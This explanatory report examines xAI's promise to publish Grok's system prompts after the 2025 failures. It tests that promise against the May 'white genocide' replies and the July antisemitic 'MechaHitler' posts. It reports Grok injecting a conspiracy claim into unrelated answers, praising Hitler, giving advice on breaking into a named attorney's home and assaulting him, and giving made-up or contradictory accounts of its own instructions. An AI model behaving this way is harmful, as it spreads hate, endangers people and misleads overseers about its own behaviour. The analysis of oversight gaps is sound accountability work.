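# xAI's publication of Grok's system prompts after the 2025 failures

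## System prompts and the other ways a developer steers Grok

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company. In May 2025, after Grok inserted claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated replies on the social network X, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, the standing instructions Grok receives before any user's message. Did xAI keep that promise, and could outsiders learn enough from the published prompts about how the company steers Grok?

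In a statement that VentureBeat reproduced, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and to let the public comment on "every prompt change that we make to Grok". Two months later Grok posted antisemitic messages, and xAI blamed instructions that had not appeared in the published files. To judge either episode, readers need to know something about how a system prompt affects a chatbot's answers and what else can have the same effect.

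The company was called xAI throughout the events of 2025 but has since changed owner and name. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought it in February 2026 on undisclosed terms (Fortune, 2026). It became SpaceXAI in July, according to Engadget's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026). In October, after President Trump began pushing the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", Musk announced that he would rename it SpaceXSI (Reuters, *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI*, 2026), and it now goes by that name.

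### Templates and the prompt in use

A system prompt is text that a developer places before a user's message to tell a chatbot how to behave. Users seldom see it. Microsoft's chatbot Sydney, released in 2023, had one with instructions to keep answers short and to decline jokes that could hurt a group of people, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?*

What xAI posts on GitHub is one step removed from that. It posts prompt templates: system prompts with conditions and blank fields that software fills in for each conversation. The first release, in May 2025, had four of them, which a Chinese developer site copied in full in Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版* (2025). These lines come from the template for the Grok 3 chat assistant, with cuts marked by dots:

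```
{%- if not disable_search %}
- You can search the web and posts on X ...
{%- endif %}
...
The current date is {{ time }}.
```

Everything inside curly braces is for the software that assembles the prompt, and the model never receives it. The line that begins with "if" tells the software to include the sentence about searching only when search is on. The software replaces the word "time" in double braces with the date. The model receives ordinary English, with no sign that any of it was optional.

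The same file has many other conditional sections. Turning on Grok's memory adds several lines about how to forget old chats, with the word "tapping" for people on phones and "clicking" for everyone else. If a user has written a preferred reply style, the software inserts it verbatim. The file also has a field named dynamic_prompt, with no indication of what goes there.

The prompt in use is the complete text the running product gives the model, with the template's fields filled in. It may differ from the published text because the fields hold something outsiders cannot see, or because xAI has changed the template without posting the change.

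### From a tag to a post

On May 14, 2025, a baseball podcast's X account asked Grok for the statistics of Gunnar Henderson, the Baltimore Orioles' shortstop. The @grok bot, which replies publicly when a user tags it on X, gave a figure and then began discussing farm attacks in South Africa. xAI published the bot's template within days, so the general process that produced the bot's replies at that time is fairly clear.

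Grok's reply depends on both the user's question and the surrounding thread. The question fills a template field called user_query, and anyone on X can put anything there. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted at length, xAI blamed the July failure on instructions that made the bot prioritize earlier posts in a thread, "including any unsavory posts". With a template like that, a hostile thread and a friendly one can produce very different replies even if xAI hasn't changed the template.

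Retrieval, which gathers material for the answer, comes next. In the May 2025 design, an earlier pass analyzed the post, and the software inserted that analysis into the template with a warning to treat it as "a first-pass internet search". None of the four published files clearly produced the analysis, so outsiders could read the instructions for writing the reply but couldn't be sure what instructions guided the research behind it. By July, according to *GROK 4 NEW Jul 13 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the Grok 4 chat prompt, the model had tools for searching X and for fetching a post with its parent posts and replies.

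Retrieval lets people outside xAI steer Grok. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname that month, it searched the internet and picked up a viral meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler", according to an xAI explanation that Willison reproduced. Retrieval also lets the developer steer Grok without using the system prompt. AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public*, an essay by a group of AI forecasters, acknowledged in a footnote that some people suspected the South Africa instruction had entered through a peripheral tool of this kind. If they were right, publishing the system prompt would not have revealed the instruction.

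The software then fills in the template and passes the result to the model, which generates the reply. The bot's May template set a 750-character limit and included an instruction to output only the final response.

A developer can run the text through an output filter, separate software that blocks or cuts off unwanted answers before they appear. There is little evidence that Grok had one in 2025. Willison at first suspected that "some other mechanism" was cutting off Grok 4 Heavy, the expensive version of the model, then added that the cause might be a bug in the user interface. Finally, after an answer is posted under the @grok account, the company can still delete it or stop the bot from replying.

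| Step | Who can change it | How quickly | Would a published prompt show the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and thread | Any user of X | At once | No, only an empty field |
| Retrieved posts and search results | Anyone who posts online; xAI, through its search tools | At once for new posts; as fast as xAI can update software for the tools | No, apart from any instructions about using the tools |
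| Prompt template | xAI staff with access | At once | Yes, if xAI posts the edited file |
| Model | xAI, through further training | Weeks or months | No |
| Output filter, if there is one | xAI | As fast as xAI can update software | No |
| Publication | xAI, which runs the account | At once | No |

Only one row has a "yes", and it comes with a condition. That row still matters because the template is where one person can change the bot's replies to everyone with the least effort.

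### Why the prompt is the quick lever

A language model's lasting dispositions are stored in its weights, the billions of numbers set by training. A system prompt is input, like the user's question, and doesn't change the weights. The software supplies the prompt again for each reply, so a sentence added to the template affects the next reply that uses it, and deleting the sentence ends the effect just as quickly.

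Post-training follows a model's initial training and changes the model's weights to shape its manner, values and refusals. AI Futures Project describes the usual sequence. The company first writes a model spec, a document of the principles and priorities it wants its model to follow. People and AI systems turn the spec into thousands of questions with good and bad answers. The model then goes through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate sample answers, and reinforcement learning, in which scores reward some answers over others. AI Futures Project says the whole process takes weeks or months. It also takes many people, and xAI's human data team included hundreds of experts training Grok on subjects from finance to science, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026).

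In July 2025, xAI was able to change Grok's prompt faster than the model itself. Users had noticed Grok 4 looking up Musk's opinions before it answered contentious questions. xAI edited the prompt right away but was still working on "a fix to the underlying model", The Decoder reported.

The difference in speed can also help outsiders work out what a company has done. Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, told 404 Media that the South Africa replies looked like the result of a system prompt. He argued that a subtler change to the weights would have affected only relevant questions and taken far longer. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech also pointed to the prompt but kept other explanations open. A bad round of fine-tuning can make a model apply a new pattern everywhere. Or xAI might have done what Anthropic did in 2024, when it adjusted its model Claude around a single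 concept and the chatbot began bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge in answer to unrelated questions. Guzdial's explanation is the simplest and matches xAI's own account. Still, a sudden, clumsy change strongly suggests a prompt edit but doesn't prove one.

System prompts also have limits, because what a model learned in training persists under new instructions and sometimes overrides them. The New York Times asked successive versions of Grok a set of political questions, and by July 11, 2025, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of them. Grok still leaned left on social topics such as abortion and discrimination, which the newspaper took as a sign of those limits, according to The Decoder.

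AI Futures Project argues that an impulsive executive will manipulate a model through its prompt, where disclosure works, but that a company with a patient plan to shift public opinion could train the slant into the model. That slant would be harder to notice and wouldn't appear in any published prompt. The group therefore wants companies to publish their model specs as well, and credits OpenAI and Anthropic with having more or less done so. A spec is a better guide than a prompt to a company's long-term intentions, but it describes what the company wanted from training, which may differ from what training produced.

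### One name, several products

Grok has had more than one system prompt since at least the first release. The Grok chat app holds private conversations on the web, on phones and inside X, while the @grok bot answers in public. In May 2025 the two had substantially different templates. The bot's template included a line calling for extreme skepticism and warning against blind deference to "mainstream authority or media". The app's template had no such instruction and consisted largely of product information, such as which features each subscription includes.

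The other two files in the release also gave different instructions. For a button on X that explains a post, xAI asked for insights "challenging mainstream narratives if necessary". For DeepSearch, a research mode, it told Grok to make the key points of an answer "diplomatic and empathetic to all sides". Each file covered only one feature, so neither a critic quoting the first nor a defender quoting the second would have been describing Grok's politics as a whole.

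Other companies' software can send text to Grok and get text back through the developer API. Those companies supply their own system prompts, so readers can learn little from xAI's templates for the app and the bot about how Grok behaves in those companies' products. Similarly, a researcher who tests Grok through the API is testing the model without the instructions that the bot gets on X.

Grok has other prompts besides these. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* describes how Grok's website at one point exposed the instructions for a set of AI personas, including a therapist, a romantic anime character and a conspiracy theorist. On its GitHub page, SpaceXAI describes the published collection as prompts for the chat assistant and the @grok bot. That is narrower than the May 2025 promise, which referred to "our Grok system prompts" without naming any product.

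### What a file on GitHub can prove

xAI posts Grok's templates in grok-prompts, a public repository on GitHub. A repository is a folder of files stored with a history of their changes, and from here on "the repository" means grok-prompts. Each recorded change is dated and called a commit. Anyone can open a commit to see which lines it removed and added. For instance, when xAI dealt with Grok 4's tendency to consult Musk's views, Willison could point to the commit and to a line it added, which began "Responses must stem from your independent analysis".

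A repository's commit history shows how a prompt changed only if the developer commits the changes as they are made. The system prompt for Grok Build, xAI's tool for writing software, is in a different repository, and Willison noted that the code there arrived in a single commit, so readers can see the finished text but not how it developed.

Even a full commit history shows only what xAI posted on GitHub and when, not which prompt the bot was using. The bot runs on xAI's servers from a separate copy of the template, which xAI can change without updating GitHub. In July 2025 Willison described xAI's process for updating the repository as manual and "clearly not adequate for the job", and urged the company to have the files update automatically whenever it deployed a new prompt. Under a manual process, an employee can deploy a prompt and forget to post it, post it late, or post different text.

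AI Futures Project asks what stops a company from publishing one prompt and using another. It points to ordinary corporate law, backed by whistleblower protections, since regulators, investors and journalists punish an outright lie more harshly than silence. That is a reasonable deterrent against deliberate fraud by a company's leadership, but it does much less to prevent mistakes by a forgetful engineer or to stop an employee from changing the live prompt without permission, which is what xAI said had happened in May.

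Outsiders can run one check of their own by asking the chatbot for its instructions. The Grok 3 chat template allowed the model to disclose them if a user explicitly asked. But a model can misquote its prompt or make one up, and AI Futures Project gave that warning about the best-known version of the South Africa instruction, which came from Grok.

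## What xAI said about the May and July 2025 episodes

xAI dates the South Africa episode from about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday, May 14, 2025, when someone changed the @grok bot's prompt. For several hours that day, many people who tagged the bot about something else got a paragraph on "white genocide", the claim that white South African farmers are the victims of an organized campaign of murder. There is no evidence that South Africa has sponsored or organized such killings, as Czopek explained in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025). Musk, a native of the country, had often promoted the claim. It was also in the news, because the Trump administration had just taken in a group of white South Africans as refugees.

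The users' questions were unrelated to South Africa. One person asked how many times HBO had renamed its streaming service, and another asked about a wrestling match, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. A third asked Grok to check a claim about the pay of Max Scherzer, a Toronto Blue Jays pitcher. Grok's reply did not mention baseball. It called the genocide claim "highly debated", gave the case for it, and added that South African courts and officials had rejected it. When users complained that an answer was off topic, Grok would apologize and immediately return to South Africa, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

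CNBC tried Grok itself and got the same kind of reply, which matters because screenshots can be faked. So did Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, who posted a photo from a dog show and asked, "is this true?" In an Associated Press story carried by Newsday (2025), she said that chatbot output normally varies, but these replies kept making nearly identical points. She concluded that someone had "hard-coded" the answer and made a mistake that made it appear far too often.

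Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reported that the replies stopped within a few hours and that many were deleted. The Daily Beast reported that most were gone by Wednesday afternoon. xAI, however, is the only source for the time of the change and for the claim that nobody had authorized it.

### The instruction Grok recited

xAI had not yet commented when a possible text of the instruction began to circulate. Zeynep Tufekci, a social scientist at Princeton, shared an exchange in which Grok recited what it called the "verbatim" wording of its system prompt. Futurism's *Smoking Gun?* reproduced it. The text directed Grok to accept "white genocide" as real and to treat farm attacks and the "Kill the Boer" chant, from an old anti-apartheid song, as racially motivated. Grok was to acknowledge that the issue was complex but to work this view into its answers "even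 if the query is unrelated".

That final clause would explain the replies about HBO and baseball, and Grok's posts did keep mentioning the song and the farm attacks. This is still weak evidence, because a chatbot can make up a prompt. In a conversation that Futurism published, Grok cited users' posts and news reports as evidence that someone had tampered with it, so it may have been repeating a theory it found there.

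Grok's answers also changed depending on who asked. It told CNBC that xAI had not programmed it to promote the claim, but it told Fortune's reporters the opposite, blaming an instruction that "conflicted with my core design" (Nolan and Smith, 2025, *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’*). VentureBeat reported that after xAI had published its own explanation, Grok began to talk about "some rogue employee", and when a Rolling Stone writer asked whether the employee was Musk, it replied that the boss wouldn't need to sneak around. A language model's answer about who edited a file on xAI's servers is worth no more than a stranger's guess.

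The replies also did not match the recited instruction. If Grok had followed it faithfully, it would have treated the claim of genocide as fact, yet the Scherzer reply ended with the courts' rejection of that claim. Grok's training may have counteracted the prompt, or the real wording may have been milder than the recited version. xAI could have settled this by publishing the text it had removed, but in its statement it described the change only as directing Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic".

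### xAI's explanation and its four promises

xAI posted that statement late on Thursday, May 15, after ignoring reporters' questions for more than a day. According to the company, the change violated its internal policies and core values, and whoever made it had circumvented the existing review process for prompt changes.

On a generous reading, this is a decent incident report. xAI gave a precise time and traced the cause to the prompt, as outside computer scientists already had. It admitted that one of its own safeguards had failed, which it could have kept quiet because the replies had already stopped. It also offered a remedy that outsiders could at least partly check.

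The statement gives much less detail about who made the change. xAI wrote that "an unauthorized modification was made" without saying who made it. The phrase "rogue employee" came from the chatbot. xAI did promise to prevent its employees from changing the prompt without review, so it seems safe to infer that an employee made this change. But the company did not disclose the person's name, their motive, what had happened to them, or how anyone had got around the review. It had also blamed an employee for an unapproved prompt change in February.

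Some observers suspected that Musk was behind the change. The day before the episode, he had shared a video of a South African road lined with white crosses, which the original poster described as one cross for each murdered white farmer. When users asked Grok about it, the bot answered that the monument commemorates farmers of every race. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says 'Unauthorized Modification' Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* suggested that Musk might have ordered the change, or that staff might have made it to please him, but acknowledged having no proof. The timing is suggestive but doesn't show that he was involved. xAI also did not explain who has the authority to approve a change, so "unauthorized" could describe an engineer acting alone or someone senior who skipped the process.

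xAI then made a set of promises. They differ a good deal in how easily an outsider can test them.

| What xAI promised | What keeping it would take | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, "starting now" | Posting the current prompt for each Grok product | Whether the files exist, but not whether the running products use them |
| Let the public review and comment on every prompt change | Posting every edit, including ones that last a few hours | The edits xAI posts; an edit it never posts leaves no trace there |
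| Keep employees from changing the prompt without review | A control that blocks any unreviewed edit | Very little, unless something goes wrong or xAI describes the control |
| Keep a monitoring team on duty around the clock | Staff who watch the replies at all hours and can act on them | How long bad replies continue before someone stops them |

xAI promised public review of prompt changes but did not commit to posting them before they took effect, so the public might comment on an edit only after it had shaped thousands of replies. Internal review was supposed to catch problems beforehand. xAI said the monitoring team was there to "respond faster if all other measures fail".

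These statements covered the prompt and the replies, but not training or other ways to steer a model. The Decoder reported that in tests in April, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as leading sources of misinformation on X, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. When someone called for openness about these other controls too, xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin replied "Good point", but the promise did not cover them.

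Platformer called the publication of prompts welcome "if the company sticks with it". It was similarly cautious about the monitoring team, which it described as a rare investment by Musk in trust and safety. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that after buying Twitter, Musk eliminated an advisory group and much of the trust and safety staff.

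### The Holocaust remark and a borrowed excuse

On the same Thursday, a user asked Grok how many Jews the Nazis had killed. Grok attributed a figure of around six million to "mainstream sources", but said it was skeptical without primary evidence because "numbers can be manipulated for political narratives". It also called the scale of the tragedy undeniable. Ha (2025) pointed out in *Grok says it’s ‘skeptical’ about Holocaust death toll, then blames ‘programming error’* that the US State Department counts gross minimization of the number of victims as Holocaust denial.

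A Grok reply the next day attributed the answer to "a May 14, 2025, programming error" and an unauthorized change. Futurism quoted another reply, which denied that the answer had been skeptical.

Grok had, in effect, extended xAI's explanation for the South Africa replies to its own Holocaust comment, and readers could easily take that excuse for xAI's. Two months later, 14 senators and two House members wrote in the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) that xAI had blamed the Holocaust comment on an "unauthorized modification". The company's May statement did use those words, but about the South Africa replies, and it did not mention the Holocaust. The Decoder noted on May 19 that xAI had not clarified whether the two incidents were connected.

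xAI's explanation, an unauthorized change to the prompt, fits the Holocaust answer poorly. The South Africa replies had stopped on Wednesday, a day before that answer. If xAI had restored the proper prompt by then, the unauthorized change could not have caused what Grok wrote on Thursday. The Decoder suggested that the answer might be a side effect of instructions to doubt mainstream narratives. But the prompt template xAI published that week already included an instruction not to defer blindly to mainstream sources. That instruction might well have led Grok to question a number associated with those sources, even without an unauthorized edit. Nobody outside xAI can tell which caused the answer, because the company did not give the hour it reversed the change. By May 21, Grok was answering questions about the Holocaust from mainstream academic sources.

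### July 4 to July 8

In June, Musk complained that Grok was too far to the left. When it told a user that right-wing political violence in the US had been more frequent and deadly, he called the answer a "major fail" and promised to work on it, according to Saeedy (2025), in *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue*. He asked people on X for "divisive facts," politically incorrect but true, to use in training. On Friday, July 4, he announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly" and that users should notice a difference, but he did not list the improvements. Over that weekend, xAI edited the published prompt to welcome politically incorrect claims, as long as they were well substantiated.

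By Sunday, people had noticed a difference in Grok's replies, and Ha (2025) reported on some of the new ones that day in *‘Improved’ Grok criticizes Democrats and Hollywood’s ‘Jewish executives’*. One user asked whether a particular group ran Hollywood and slipped subversive themes into films. According to The Algemeiner's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Promoted Antisemitic Conspiracy Trope After New Upgrade*, Grok's answer began with "Yes" and went on to mention Jewish executives.

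Grok's posts on Tuesday, July 8, were far worse. An account under the name Cindy Steinberg had mocked children who died in floods at a Christian summer camp in Texas. Grok replied by pointing to the surname and adding a catchphrase that antisemites use about Jewish names. It then wrote that people with such surnames often appeared in "anti-white" activism. When someone asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem, it named Adolf Hitler, and in another reply it endorsed roundups and camps. It also began calling itself "MechaHitler". By the senators' count, it repeated one antisemitic trope more than 100 times in an hour.

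Grok also threatened individuals. At a user's request, it gave advice on breaking into the home of Will Stancil, a Minnesota attorney who often argues about politics on X, and on sexually assaulting him. It used the times of his posts to estimate when he would be asleep. Other users joined in, and Stancil told The Wall Street Journal that hundreds of such posts followed.

xAI stopped the bot's replies that day and deleted several of the antisemitic posts, as CBS News reported. In a message on the Grok account, the company wrote that it had acted "to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) has the message, in which xAI also credited the users of X with helping it to find problems and "update the model". The wording about a ban suggests some kind of filter on the output, though xAI did not describe one.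 Musk gave his own diagnosis on July 9: Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please.

### The apology, step by step

xAI's full explanation came in a thread on the Grok account in the night of July 11 to 12. The company apologized for "the horrific behavior that many experienced" and gave an account with several linked claims, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quoted at length.

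1. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, xAI updated a "code path upstream of" the bot. Upstream code does its work before the model receives any text. Here it affected the instructions that went into the bot's prompt.
2. The update brought back "deprecated" instructions. Programmers call something deprecated when they have declared it obsolete but have not yet deleted it. On this account nobody had to edit the prompt template, since the software added the old lines by itself.
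3. The old lines changed how the bot treated other people's posts. xAI looked for the culprits with ablations, tests in which researchers take out one piece at a time and see whether the problem goes away. It settled on three instructions: to have no fear of offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone and context of a post, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. Together, xAI concluded, they made the bot put engagement ahead of its values and reinforce any hate speech already in the thread.
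4. The old instructions were live for 16 hours, until xAI disabled the bot. That puts the shutdown at about 3 p.m. Pacific time on July 8.
5. The language model was not at fault. xAI called the cause independent of the model that powers the bot.
6. xAI had removed the old code and "refactored", or restructured, the whole system, and it would publish the bot's new system prompt on GitHub.

In August, Lily Lim, xAI's head of legal affairs, gave much the same account in a letter to House members, which Jewish Insider obtained. She called the incident "a bug, plain and simple" and said xAI had not changed the model's parameters, training data or fine-tuning in connection with it. She also said that other services using the model had not been affected.

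This explanation has a lot in its favor. xAI quoted the lines it blamed and named a method for finding them, which is far more than it had offered in May. The mechanism is also believable. X is full of hostile threads, and a bot instructed to match the tone of a thread will turn hostile in many of them. Once a few users find that it will go along with them, others push it further, much as they did with Stancil. Alex Mahadevan, who works on AI at the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, told PolitiFact that a single sentence can fundamentally change how these systems respond. An update that reactivates forgotten code is also an ordinary kind of software failure, so all of this could have happened without anyone at xAI wanting it.

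### What the July account leaves out

The biggest problem with xAI's explanation is the timing. The replies about Jewish executives were in the news on July 6, but by xAI's account the faulty update went live late on July 7. Those replies were milder than the later ones, and at least one answered a leading question, so they may have had a different cause, such as the changes Musk had just announced or the model's existing tendencies. If so, the update explains only the steep escalation of antisemitic output that was already under way.

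xAI also did not account for the edit it had made on purpose. The published prompt had included the line about politically incorrect claims since July 6, and xAI removed it on the night of July 8, according to GitHub logs consulted by The Wall Street Journal. xAI may have removed it simply as a precaution. But the company had approved the line, which pushed Grok in roughly the same direction as the old instructions, and did not list it among the causes. It would have been useful to know whether the ablations also covered that line.

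xAI's claim about the model can mean two things. If xAI meant that nobody had altered the model that week, Lim's letter supports the claim and no one has produced evidence against it. If it meant that the model played no part, the claim is much harder to accept. The three instructions don't mention Jews or Hitler. Those references came from the model, as did its tendency to continue once a thread had turned ugly. In a letter that Congressman Josh Gottheimer's office publicized in *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Sound the Alarm* (2025), House members asked why a reasonable observer shouldn't conclude that such output reflected patterns in Grok's training data and weights. According to Engadget, Grok produced Nazi references in some cases without any prompting, which is hard to explain by mirroring alone, although a thread's tone can affect a reply even when no one asks for anything hateful.

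Musk seemed to blame the model. On July 12, after the apology, he wrote that he had spent hours trying to fix the problem with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", according to Maginative. A foundation model is the general model that a company trains first and then adapts. He was writing about how hard it is to keep Grok from both left-wing and Nazi extremes, so he may have accepted the bug as the trigger. But if a prompt can't keep the model away from "mechahitler", the model is part of the explanation. The company's message on July 8 had also mentioned "training". Grok posted a reply that afternoon blaming "an earlier model iteration", but that deserves no more weight than the "rogue employee" explanation did.

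### Two accounts side by side

xAI blamed both episodes on the text supplied to the model and denied that the bot's behavior reflected company policy. It said that in May someone deliberately added an instruction to the prompt and bypassed review to do it, while in July an ordinary software update changed the instructions unintentionally.

The May promises mostly guarded against a person editing the prompt. Requiring review of every prompt edit does not cover code that inserts instructions from somewhere else, unless reviewers also check that code and the complete text it produces. The repository did not help outsiders either, because it did not contain the instructions that xAI blamed.

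xAI was also more open about the wording in July than in May, and less open about how the decisions were made. The old lines were "deprecated", which implies that someone at xAI had once written them for Grok and that the company had later dropped them. Readers of the apology could not learn when xAI had used them, why it gave them up, or whether anyone had seen trouble at the time. An instruction to offend the politically correct is hardly a random glitch in a company whose owner had spent June asking for politically incorrect facts. In May, xAI could at least call the offending text a violation of its values. In July the text had been its own.

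### Sixteen hours

xAI had nearly eight weeks before the July update to put its promised safeguards in place. The new checks may have covered only edits to the prompt, in which case xAI may have met the exact terms of its promise even though the text reaching the model changed without review. Alternatively, the checks may have covered the update, and the reviewers missed what it would do. The first explanation seems more likely because xAI described the return of the old lines as unexpected, but the company has not confirmed either.

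Testing should have given xAI another chance to catch the problem. Lim wrote that xAI conducts "extensive evaluations" before any update to Grok. Testing the updated bot on a few argumentative threads, with the complete prompt in place, would probably have exposed the problem, since xAI later found the lines responsible by experiment within days. So either xAI didn't test this update or its tests didn't include such threads. The public can't examine the tests. Fortune (2025) reported that month that xAI claimed to have evaluated Grok internally but gave no details, and that the company had released Grok 4 without the safety report that leading AI labs typically publish.

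The evidence on monitoring is more direct because xAI supplied the times. The update went live at about 11 p.m., and the company "observed undesired responses" on the morning of July 8. A team on duty all night should have been watching during the hours in between. The bot may have posted little that was extreme before people in the US woke up, but no public hourly count of its replies is available to settle this. Even if xAI noticed the problem just before noon, it still left the bot running for about three more hours, and the bot could repeat a slur more than a hundred times in an hour.

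Anyone can see that a bot praising Hitler should stop posting, without knowing which line of code is responsible. xAI might still have hesitated, because staff had to work out what was wrong and because switching off a feature that X's users rely on is expensive and very public. In May, xAI had promised a team that would respond faster when everything else failed. But the response in July was no faster than the one in May, before the team existed, when the change went in at 3:15 a.m. and most of the replies were gone by the afternoon.

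In its July 8 message, xAI wrote that it had acted "since being made aware of the content" and thanked the millions of users on X for letting it identify problems quickly. This wording suggests that xAI heard about the posts from users rather than from its own monitors. The monitoring team may still have existed, since such a team can reasonably take reports from users. A week later, in a statement quoted by Willison, xAI announced that it had "spotted" two further problems with Grok 4 and was "actively monitoring" the model. Users had already been writing about one of them, Grok's searches for Musk's opinions.

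In the letter of July 21, the senators and representatives reminded xAI of its May promise to prevent unreviewed changes and asked, "What checks and measures did xAI enact?" They set a deadline of August 11. Lim's August letter went to the House members who had written earlier in July. She listed new pre-release testing, the deletion of the old instructions and "ongoing monitoring". Tom Suozzi, the New York Democrat who had led that group, thanked the company for a thorough response. Jewish Insider's account of Lim's letter does not describe the May checks or give the number of people watching the bot on the night of July 7.

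## What the public repository shows about updates

Of the promises xAI made in May 2025, only the publication of Grok's prompts left a detailed public record. Anyone can open the repository and see which files xAI posted and when it changed them. Outsiders have no similar way to check who was on duty on the night of July 7.

SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page that tracks activity in the repository, lists the four features in the first release: the Grok 3 chat assistant, DeepSearch, the explain button on X and the @grok bot. A news report from that week, *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*, opened with the instruction to be "extremely skeptical" and noted that xAI and Anthropic were among the few major AI companies it had checked that made their system prompts public. The failure had made xAI one of the more open companies in the industry about system prompts.

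The repository uses the GNU Affero General Public License, version 3. It lets anyone copy, study and reuse the prompts, but people who build something on them must release their own version under the same terms, even if they only run it as an online service. xAI uses a much looser license for most of its other public code. Only xAI's promise obliged it to post anything. The license didn't, because a copyright owner doesn't need a license to use its own work.

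### The missing edit from May

The first release did not include the South Africa instruction that had caused the failure. According to The Decoder, xAI had already restored the bot's previous prompt before it published anything, and it posted that restored version on GitHub. To see the instruction, a reader would have needed two earlier commits, one that added it and one that removed it. xAI had a review process for prompt changes, so it presumably had an internal record of both and could have published that too.

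The four files xAI published on GitHub contained Grok's normal instructions. They showed how xAI wanted Grok to behave in general, but did not include what it had told Grok to say about South Africa. The Decoder's May 19 report that the prompts "responsible for Grok's answers" were now on GitHub could give the wrong idea about this.

xAI also said it would publish a changelog, according to *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’*. The commits serve as a basic one, but a better changelog would also give the reason for each change. xAI's commits from July 2025 include some that came with reasons and some that didn't.

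### Ten days in July

On the weekend of July 4, xAI added two instructions to the bot's prompt. One was the line welcoming politically incorrect claims. The other, which Willison copied in full, required a deep analysis of diverse sources whenever a question involved current events, subjective claims or statistics. It also directed Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and added, "No need to repeat this to the user." Anyone could read this instruction on GitHub, though Grok might never have mentioned the assumption in a chat.

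At least one outsider compared the new prompt with the version from May: Lucas Hansen, a programmer and cofounder of CivAI, a nonprofit that teaches people about what AI can do. The older prompt warned Grok against automatically deferring to the mainstream media, and the newer one told it to assume bias. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* that Hansen called the update more aggressive than before. Hansen dated the change to Monday, July 7, a day later than the date in the GitHub logs that The Wall Street Journal consulted.

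That story came out at 10:53 a.m. Eastern time on July 8, about seven hours before xAI switched the bot off. So the repository let the public see one likely reason for Grok's shift to the right while it was still happening, which is a success for the promise. But xAI had given no reason for the edit, and the public could comment only once it was already affecting replies. The story also couldn't include the old instructions that xAI later blamed for the worst posts, because they weren't in the repository.

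xAI then took the "politically incorrect" line out. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, quote the commit that deleted it and date it July 9. The Wall Street Journal put the removal on the night of July 8, and a difference in time zones probably explains the gap.

A commit of July 12, which Neumann and colleagues also quote, restored Grok's permission to give politically incorrect answers, four days after the bot had praised Hitler. It added the sentence "Your response can be politically incorrect as long as it is well substantiated," along with a statement that Grok was not afraid to make fair and rational criticisms. xAI had promised in its apology to publish the bot's new prompt, and it seems to have done so within the day, making the change visible to the public.

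The New York Times instead dates the return of the "politically incorrect" permission to July 15. According to its chronology, summarized in The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, xAI gave Grok new instructions on July 11, including one not to "blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media", then restored an earlier prompt containing the permission on July 15. The July 12 and July 15 dates may both be right, because the July 12 sentence was a rewording. MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* describes the prompt data on GitHub after the mid-July fixes and quotes the original wording from the weekend of July 4. On either account, the line was gone for about a week at most.

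The line permitting politically incorrect statements may never have left xAI's products entirely. Grok 4 came out on July 9, the date of the commit that deleted the line from Grok 3's prompt. Two days later, The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reported that Grok 4's prompt allowed such statements. xAI had removed the line from one file and launched a new model with the same line in another, so a reader who saw only the deletion would have wrongly concluded that xAI had dropped the idea.

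### Two fixes that came with reasons

The mid-July commits are the best example of xAI doing what it had promised. They addressed two odd behaviors in Grok 4, and xAI explained both.

The first was that Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions when answering some questions. When asked for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject. It did the same for abortion and the First Amendment, but not for a question about the best type of mango. By July 13, according to The Decoder, xAI had added a note to the prompt acknowledging that taking preferences from the public statements of Grok's developers was "not the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI".

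On July 15, xAI explained that when a user asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions but that xAI had made it, so it looked up what the company or Musk had said and sided with them. xAI then added the line about "independent analysis" to tell Grok not to rely on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

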